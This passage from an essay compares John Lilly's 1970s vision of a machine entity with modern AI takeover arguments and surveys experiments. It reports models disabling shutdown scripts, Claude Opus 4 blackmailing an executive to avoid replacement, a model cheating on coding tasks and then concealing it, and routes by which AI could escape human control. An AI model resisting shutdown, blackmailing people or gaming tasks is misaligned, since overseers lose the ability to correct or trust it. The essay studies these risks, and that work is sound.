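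Lilly may also have owned Stapledon's earlier novel *Last and First Men* (1930). He cites the edition of *Star Maker* by Dover, a New York publisher that had issued the two novels in one volume. In *Last and First Men*, human beings have to leave the Earth and settle on Venus, which is covered by ocean. They split the water to make oxygen, which ruins the planet for the intelligent creatures living in the sea, and the humans then exterminate those creatures. With machines in place of the humans, the story is very close to the end of Lilly's message. Lilly's preface mentions only *Star Maker*, so the earlier novel is a likely source but not a confirmed one.

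The evidence that Wiener influenced Lilly's warning is good but incomplete. Lilly's bibliography in *Programming and Metaprogramming* lists *Cybernetics* (1948), in which Wiener had warned that automatic machines would devalue the human brain as steam engines had devalued the human arm. It also lists John von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain*, a 1962 volume on the theory of artificial intelligence and several papers on self-organising machines. Anyone who had read these works would have known that computers might learn.

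It is harder to say whether Lilly read the 1960 lecture. The lecture appeared in *Science*, where he later published a paper on dolphins. The same issue, dated 6 May 1960, contained a report called "Physiological Measurements on a Live Whale" a few pages after Wiener's article. Lilly was then setting up a laboratory to study dolphins, so he had a good reason to open that issue.

Good's paper began as a talk in October 1962 at a conference on "biocommunications" at the University of California's Neuropsychiatric Institute in Los Angeles. An attendance list would show whether Lilly, one of the best-known researchers on communication between species, was there. By coincidence, Louis West later admitted Lilly to the same institute as a patient, in the year of the machine message.

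The only evidence that Butler or *Colossus* influenced Lilly is that his warning resembles theirs. By the 1970s, Butler's idea had spread so widely through Turing, Wiener and many science fiction stories that Lilly could have absorbed it without reading *Erewhon*.

### Readers who wanted the dolphins

The publisher used the warning to promote the later editions. Their back cover advertises Lilly's latest report on the "solid state conspiracy", according to a transcription by Erowid, an online library about psychoactive drugs. The phrase is misleading because people in Lilly's forecast lose control through a long series of sensible decisions that nobody planned as a whole.

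Unlike the cover, Timothy Leary's foreword, dated 1 December 1987, never mentions Lilly's prophecy that computers would end organic life. Leary compared Lilly to Columbus and Isaac Newton. He was excited by the earlier book on the human biocomputer, and he told readers to think of their brains as "wet ware" and their minds as software. Leary had become a great enthusiast for personal computers, so the prophecy was of little use to him.

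Lilly's admirers in the computer world were similarly selective, and he did not correct them. Digital Garage, a Tokyo internet company, sponsored an official Lilly website that opened in August 1996, and Joichi Ito, who later directed the MIT Media Lab, helped with it. Lilly thanked them in his new introduction. He also hoped that the Japanese would refit their whaling harpoons with computer technology and use them to communicate with whales, although twenty-two years earlier he had believed that solid-state minds were behind the killing of whales.

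Lilly's warning got more notice on the Extropians mailing list, where two people discussed the machines. In July 1997, during a discussion of carbon-based evolution, one member described the entity as roughly the sum of all the silicon-based "life forms" on Earth and recommended reading the vision. This member understood the forecast and left out the comet and the whales. Hara Ra, who preferred to welcome such an entity, also understood it.

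Lilly's exact phrase had meanwhile appeared in fiction. In David Zindell's novel *Neverness* (1988), a pilot flies into the Solid State Entity, a goddess whose brain consists of many moon-sized parts spread through a nebula. She questions him and lets him go. The unusual name suggests that Zindell had come across Lilly's book, but "solid-state" was a common engineering term, so he could have thought of it himself.

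The best-known trace of Lilly in popular culture is probably *Ecco the Dolphin*, a 1992 video game for Sega's home console. A storm sucks a dolphin's pod into the sky, and he searches the oceans and travels through time to find them. They were taken by the Vortex, aliens who harvest food from the Earth's seas, and near the end the dolphin has to fight his way through the aliens' machine. The designer, Ed Annunziata, said many years later that he had never taken LSD but had read a lot of Lilly, so the title is probably not a coincidence.

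The game took up Lilly's dolphins and a threat to the sea from space, but not his warning about machines. The Vortex are living creatures who want to eat, and no human in the game builds anything that gets out of control.

Two Hollywood films drew on other parts of Lilly's life. *The Day of the Dolphin* (1973) is about a scientist who teaches dolphins to speak and plotters who want to use them to assassinate the President. *Altered States* (1980) is about a researcher who takes drugs in an isolation tank and turns into an ape-man. Lilly told *Omni* that the second film reminded him of Craig Enright, who had howled like a chimpanzee under ketamine.

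Michael Almereyda and Courtney Stephens brought these strands together in *John Lilly and the Earth Coincidence Control Office*, a documentary narrated by Chloë Sevigny. It premiered at the Rotterdam film festival in 2025 and opened in the United States on 27 March 2026. The film begins with images from *Ecco the Dolphin*. A review quoted by The Film Stage praises it for following how ideas enter the mainstream, and mentions the campaign to save the whales and the LSD that Lilly gave his dolphins. In The Microdose's *Dolphins, LSD, and floating tanks*, Stephens says she was drawn to Lilly partly because he "circulates as a set of ideas", much as a musician does. She also talks there about consciousness, water, Esalen and animal rights, but doesn't mention the machines.

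The film does cover them, according to Hankins, whose essay appeared two weeks after its American release. But she describes solid-state intelligence as a malevolent force that makes people forget they are spiritual beings and keeps them inside a "consensus simulation". In her account, people resist it by meditating and paying attention to coincidences. Lilly did believe that the force was seductive, but he also believed that it worked through actual computers in factories and armies, and he wanted people to build computers differently. Hankins leaves out the computers, and with them everything in his warning that an engineer or a government could act on.

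### Whether Lilly influenced AI safety

Lilly described an uncontrollable, self-programming machine mind decades before most people had heard of AI safety, the research field that tries to prevent AI from causing disasters. The field's own accounts trace its origins to other people. Lilly would count as one of its founders only if somebody in the field had read his warning and used it.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts with Good's intelligence explosion and then attributes later versions of it to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The early entries in Muehlhauser's timeline of the subject include Turing in 1951 and Good in 1959. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also quotes Good's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014).

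The links between these people can be explained without Lilly. Turing and Wiener both mentioned Butler. Good had worked with Turing, Vinge quoted Good, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that reading Vinge set him on his course.

The roboticist Hans Moravec spent years building robots at Stanford before publishing *Mind Children* (1988), another early book on machines that outgrow humanity. He welcomed the machines as humanity's descendants, so if he read Lilly's warning, he did not accept it.

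If Lilly's ideas reached the field, the most likely route is the Extropians list, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in it in the late 1990s. Either could have seen the July 1997 recommendation, but Yudkowsky had already published his first long essay on superhuman intelligence, *Staring into the Singularity*, in 1996.

Similar ideas also arise without influence. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, describes a surprisingly strong overlap between Wiener's 1960 lecture and the forum's own themes. If readers there could work through much of Wiener's argument before noticing that he had made it, they could certainly do the same with Lilly's vision, which appeared in a book about ketamine.

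A direct test of Lilly's influence on AI safety would be to search the complete writings of Moravec, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their colleagues for his name, and check whether any mention concerns his warning about machines or only his work with dolphins. Without such a search, the claim that he influenced the field is unsupported, though nobody can rule it out.

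## How the warning compares with today's case for AI takeover

Lilly never explained why his machine entity wanted to survive. Modern writers on AI takeover, in which humans lose control of the future to artificial intelligence, often start with that question. Some answer that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. Others think economic competition or a kind of natural selection could cause people to lose control even to machines that don't want power.

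### Why a chess robot would resist the off switch

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro presented a well-known early answer at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, thirty years after *The Scientist* came out. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) begins with a robot that only plays chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) shortens the argument enough that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to his friends. A robot can't play chess while it is off, so one with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on.

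The argument assumes that the machine gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest average result. Suppose the robot counts only the games it wins, and expects to win 1,000 more if it stays on. If it lets someone switch it off, it wins none. If it resists and has one chance in ten of succeeding, it can expect

0.1 × 1,000 = 100 games.

So the robot resists, though it doesn't fear death or dislike the person at the switch. Its designer could subtract points for resisting, but to deter it, the penalty would have to be worth more than 100 games, or more than 100,000 if the robot expected to win a million.

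In the transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) derived other "drives" in the same way. More energy and materials help with almost any goal, so the machine would gather them even if others lost out. It would also stop people from changing its goals. In his example, a machine that loves books would resist an arsonist who wants to make it burn them, because the change would be a disaster by its current standards.

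Lilly had reached this last conclusion without the reasoning, since his entity keeps people away from its hardware for the same reason.

Nick Bostrom named the general idea instrumental convergence and developed it in *Superintelligence*. He combined it with the claim that a machine at any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. In an example he first used in 2003, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

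Omohundro described a way for a machine to go wrong without taking over anything. If the chess robot's goal is a high number in the part of its memory that counts wins, it can raise the number without playing. He compared this to the experiment in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains, which also led Lilly to look for start zones in monkeys. Such a robot might be harmless, but it would still have a reason to stop anyone from resetting the counter.

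### Goals that nobody chose

Lilly pictured programmers writing instructions until the machines could write their own. Today's engineers adjust billions of numbers in an AI system instead of writing out its behaviour. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each number in whatever direction improves the system's measured performance. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that this method produces capable machines with goals that nobody chose.

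They compare gradient descent with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who got enough energy from food, and one result was a taste for sweetness. When people became clever enough to invent new foods, they made sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no useful energy. An alien who knew only what evolution had selected for might have predicted that people would drink jet fuel, because it is rich in energy.

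Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to Mink, an imaginary chatbot that a company trains to delight its users. Suppose Mink becomes very powerful and pursues exactly what its training rewarded. It might keep people drugged in cages because that is the most efficient way to get expressions of delight. If its goal has drifted slightly, it might replace people with artificial conversation partners that never get sad. If the goal has drifted further, it might seek strings of text that mean nothing to anyone.

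These are illustrations, and the behaviour observed in real systems is much milder. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version of Anthropic's assistant Claude, released in early 2025, that cheated on programming tasks. When users pointed this out, it apologised and then cheated again where they were less likely to notice. This is good evidence that training can produce behaviour the engineers did not want, but it does not show how far a much more capable machine's goals would differ from the intended ones.

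They conclude that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build a superintelligence, an AI better than every human at almost every mental task. They expect it to have no use for people. A human body needs about 100 watts, and they doubt that a person could do more for the machine with that power than the machine could do for itself. They also doubt that it would keep people as pets, since it could design something it liked better.

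The oceans disappear in their account too. The machine's factories build more factories until the only limit is how fast the Earth can lose heat to space. A hotter planet loses heat faster, so the machine lets the surface reach a few hundred degrees, and the oceans boil. Lilly's entity removes water because water harms it, but here the loss of the oceans is a side effect of running the factories at full power. This is more believable because it doesn't depend on what damages electronics, and because boiling the oceans takes about one twenty-fifth of the energy needed to lift them off the planet.

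### Losing influence without an enemy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that requires neither a superintelligence nor a hostile machine. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the customer earns a wage too. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even dictators have some reason to educate people and keep them content.

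AI that did most jobs more cheaply than people would remove this dependence. An insurance company that let a good enough AI make its decisions would be faster and cheaper than one that had a person check each decision, and it would take the slower company's customers. This would happen even if neither company wanted machines to run the economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend some of the profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to voters.

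In the milder outcome, people stay rich but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they cannot afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". The inhabitants of Lilly's domed cities live much the same way.

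This argument is the closest modern match for the first half of Lilly's message. Lilly wrote that man would gradually hand machines the problems of "his own society, his own maintenance, and his own survival". Both accounts describe a voluntary handover in which each step brings a benefit.

Kulveit and colleagues add that people who see the danger might not stop, because a company that refuses AI loses to one that uses it. In Lilly's account, the machines are competent and the galaxy's broadcasts make them sound helpful, so people who saw the danger could presumably refuse. The newer account also doesn't require a single planetary mind, which is one of the least well-supported steps in Lilly's forecast.

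*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. The objection is reasonable, because AI companies need customers, electricity and political permission, and a society with mass unemployment might stop providing them long before machines could manage alone. It applies much more strongly to Lilly's forecast, which requires machine development to continue through several centuries of wars, shortages and changes of government.

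### Natural selection among machines

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection acts on anything that varies and competes, including AI systems. He argues that the systems that spread most will shape the future, and he expects many of them to be selfish because selfish species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones.

"Selfish" here describes an effect and does not require selfish thoughts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI that helps people develop a more intelligent successor that happens to be harder to understand. The developers keep the successor because it works better, and lose a little control. The debugging programs in Lilly's message have a very similar effect.

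The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development so far looks more like dog breeding. Breeders can choose docile animals to reproduce, and AI companies can likewise choose obedient systems, even in a ruthless market. Butler's account of people keeping the machines that served them best implied the same. But Boudry and Friederich agree that machines could become very dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision. By that standard, the danger in Lilly's forecast begins when the machines can build more of themselves.

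The theory closest to the second half of Lilly's message is substrate-needs convergence, which comes from Forrest Landry, a philosopher of design, and Remmelt Ellen, who has explained Landry's work to AI researchers. A substrate is the material something is made of. Landry and Ellen argue that self-sustaining machinery would gradually bring about conditions that suit its own material but kill organic life.

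Ellen's version in *The convergent dynamic we missed* starts with the fact that parts wear out. An AI that no longer depended on people would have to make its own replacements, so it would need mines, chemical plants and chip factories. Its parts would vary, and so would their effects on their surroundings. Parts whose effects helped produce more parts like them would become more common, whether or not anyone planned it.

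Human bodies run on continuous chemical reactions near room temperature. Hardware works because its materials mostly don't react, and it can withstand a much wider range of conditions. The machinery would therefore gradually change the planet in ways people could not survive. According to Ellen, control systems would not prevent this, because they would remove only the harmful changes they could detect, and the others would spread.

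In the discussion of *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, Ellen lists the conditions that machines need, including "extreme temperatures, low oxygen and water, and toxic chemicals". Lilly describes a very similar conflict over surroundings. The timescales also agree. Landry estimates that selection would destroy the world's ecosystems in under 500 years, and in Lilly's message roughly 500 years pass between the first self-programming machines and the last human being. But Ellen gives no calculation for the figure, only reasons to expect fast change, such as factories that can replace hardware in days or months. Lilly's dates came from a vision, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.

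The main difference is that Lilly's entity decides to remove the air, while Landry's theory requires no such decision. The theory therefore avoids some objections, such as why an intelligent machine would choose such a laborious project. It still faces the objection that a cheap casing keeps out damp air. If casings work, selection should favour parts with good casings, and those parts would gain little from a change in the atmosphere.

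Living things have changed the whole planet without planning to. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the microbes that began releasing oxygen about 2.5 billion years ago and poisoned most other life. Most of the oxygen-producing microbes died of it too. The episode supports the fear that a spreading population could make the Earth uninhabitable by accident, but it counts against the idea that the changes would reliably suit that population.

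*Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, claims that nobody could build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life, even in principle. One critic in the discussion with Ellen answered that intelligent beings can resist a material incentive for a very long time, as India's Hindu majority has done by declining to eat cattle. Ellen replied that examples from human society do not apply to self-sufficient machinery. Ellen may be right, but proving something impossible requires ruling out every way of doing it, and this general argument from selection does not do that.

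### The arguments side by side

| Argument | Cause of conflict | Route to power | Role of human consent | Fate of humans | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilly's message | Air and water damage the machines | People hand over industry and the machines merge | They agree at first and later have no say | Domed cities, then extinction | Give machines human needs, or stop developing them |
| Unintended goals | The machine wants something that leaves no room for people | It outwits everyone | People build it without knowing what it will want | Extinction, perhaps quickly | Do not build superintelligence |
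| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions no longer need people | Companies and governments replace people to keep up with rivals | People agree to each step but nobody chooses the result | Loss of influence and perhaps of food and shelter | Measure and protect human influence |
| Selection among AIs | Selfish systems spread fastest | People and markets copy whatever succeeds | People choose systems without seeing the long-term effect | Loss of control, possibly catastrophe | Design AI motives carefully and reward cooperation |
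| Substrate needs | Machinery and organic life need different conditions | Self-sufficient machinery maintains and spreads itself | People can refuse only before it exists | Extinction within about 500 years | Never build it |

Lilly's forecast begins like gradual disempowerment and ends like substrate-needs convergence. He doesn't explain how machines built to serve people come to have other goals. He says only that their "original design to help Man was fast left behind them".

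Omohundro's argument explains why a machine with the wrong goal would protect itself, but it makes this sentence harder to accept. If the machines had the goal of helping people, they would resist losing it, just as the book-loving machine resists the arsonist. Lilly's account therefore works only if the goal was wrong from the start or changed before the machines could protect it. Yudkowsky and Soares spend a chapter on how training could produce a wrong goal. In 1974, Lilly could hardly have anticipated their explanation, since he expected programmers to write the machines' instructions.

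### "Identify with Man's own survival"

Lilly's remedy addresses what researchers now call the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares recall choosing the term "alignment" with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2014. They meant the problem of making an AI want, and ultimately do, the exact and complicated things that people want.

Survival is only a small part of that. The people in Mink's cages survive, and a machine that cared only about human survival might keep everyone indoors for life. Alignment researchers therefore usually want an AI to respect people's choices, tell them the truth and let them correct it. Being able to correct the machines would have helped the people in Lilly's story, who lose the ability to change them long before the machines do any harm.

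Lilly also thought that machines would share human goals only if their structure resembled the human one. *Limits to Control*, a page Ellen edited, comes close to this reasoning. It defines an AI as safe if the surroundings it produces stay within the range that living things need. A thinking machine made of flesh would need nearly the same range. Lilly's proposal for genetically engineered brains therefore answers Landry better than it answers Yudkowsky and Soares, because they worry about a machine's goals, and a brain in a body can have almost any goal.

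A more promising version of the idea draws on one of their parables, in which two birdlike aliens discuss why members of their species tend to agree about right and wrong as they grow wiser. One explains that their shared genes build similar brains, so the same arguments persuade them. On this view, a machine whose mind worked like a human one might come to care about similar things, whatever it was made of.

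In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the researcher Steven Byrnes suggests finding out how the human brain produces social instincts, such as sympathy, so that engineers could build similar ones into an AI. Nobody yet knows how those instincts work in enough detail to copy them. Even if engineers succeeded, the AI would be only about as trustworthy as a person.

### How much people have handed over

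In Lilly's warning, people hand over programming to machines first, and mines and factories last. At Anthropic, an AI company, the first step was well under way by 2025. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They said they used Claude, the company's AI model, in about 60 per cent of their work, but most thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it.

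AI has improved a great deal since that survey, and people may not keep directing the work for long. If AI becomes better than people at choosing what to work on, a company that insists on human direction will work more slowly than one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure.

The later steps are much further off. Companies use AI in mines and chip factories, but people still maintain the equipment, move the materials and decide what to build. Lilly's machines become independent only when they can do all of this themselves.

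### Models that avoided a shutdown

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems protect themselves. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported one such test in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave a model a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, they warned it that asking for the next problem would run a program that shut the computer down. The model could finish the problems only by disabling that program.

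In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100. In later versions, some models interfered up to 97 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers worded and placed the instructions.

This looks like Omohundro's chess robot, which stays on to finish its games. But the models had also been given conflicting instructions to solve the problems and to accept the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the early test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they told the models that accepting the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. Palisade's later tests found some resistance even with clearer wording. The conflicting instructions therefore explain much of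 the behaviour, though probably not all of it.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study for Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of an invented company's email account. Each model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Some models also tried blackmail when they faced replacement but their goals did not conflict with the company's.

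The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few alternatives to blackmail, and the models may have recognised it as fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which its output described it as a test. Models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down, so they may have been imitating those stories. An AI that did this while running a real company's email would still do real harm.

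Neither experiment found the stable desire to survive that Lilly attributed to his entity. They do show that a machine can act to prevent its own shutdown even when nobody gave it that goal, a step Lilly left unexplained.

### What the sceptics say

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for offering parables and vague theory where readers would expect evidence. One of the three parts of their book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer who agrees with about half of their case thinks they prove much less than they claim.

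Yudkowsky and Soares say they can predict the outcome without knowing the path to it, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracking each molecule. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people trust the prediction about ice after seeing ice melt many times, and nobody has yet seen how a superintelligence behaves.

Lilly's warning has less evidence behind it than today's case for AI takeover, since he had only a vision. But it is easier to prove wrong because he gave dates. For example, he predicted that people would be living in domed cities by 2100, which can be checked then.

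The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raised a more technical objection in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what a perfectly rational machine would do if its desires were random, and found that it would tend to protect its desires, leave less to chance and keep its options open. He found no general tendency for it to preserve itself or gather resources, and concluded that the argument gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

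A defender can answer that companies do not choose goals at random. They want AI that carries out long projects, and most long projects go better if the machine keeps running and has more resources. Gallow's result does not affect Lilly's forecast, because Lilly's entity values survival as an end in itself, but Lilly would have to explain why anyone gave it that desire.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* divides the takeover argument into three steps: people build superhuman AI, it gains great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make it use that power well. Many doubters reject the second step because a program has no body. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it could pay people to act for it. They mention an AI account on the social network X that asked for money and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, although its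 human creator was looking after it.

This objection is weaker against Lilly, because his machines don't have to break out of anything if people give them the factories. His forecast therefore depends more on whether people would do so. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that companies will keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. That is a good reason to expect a slow handover while the mistakes last. The argument is weaker if the machines become reliable, as they do in Lilly's forecast, where people hand over control because the machines do the work so well.

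Sceptics also ask why powerful machines would bother with the Earth when they could have the rest of the solar system. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the Earth makes up 0.2 per cent of the solar system's mass outside the Sun, and that someone with $50 billion will not give away $100 million just because it is 0.2 per cent of the total. The Earth is also where the machine starts, so it is the easiest planet to use first. Ellen replies that a population of competing machines could not agree to leave, any more than an invasive species in Australia could decide to move to another island.

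Neither reply works for Lilly's version. His entity is a single mind, so it could decide to leave Earth, and the Moon already has the vacuum it wants.
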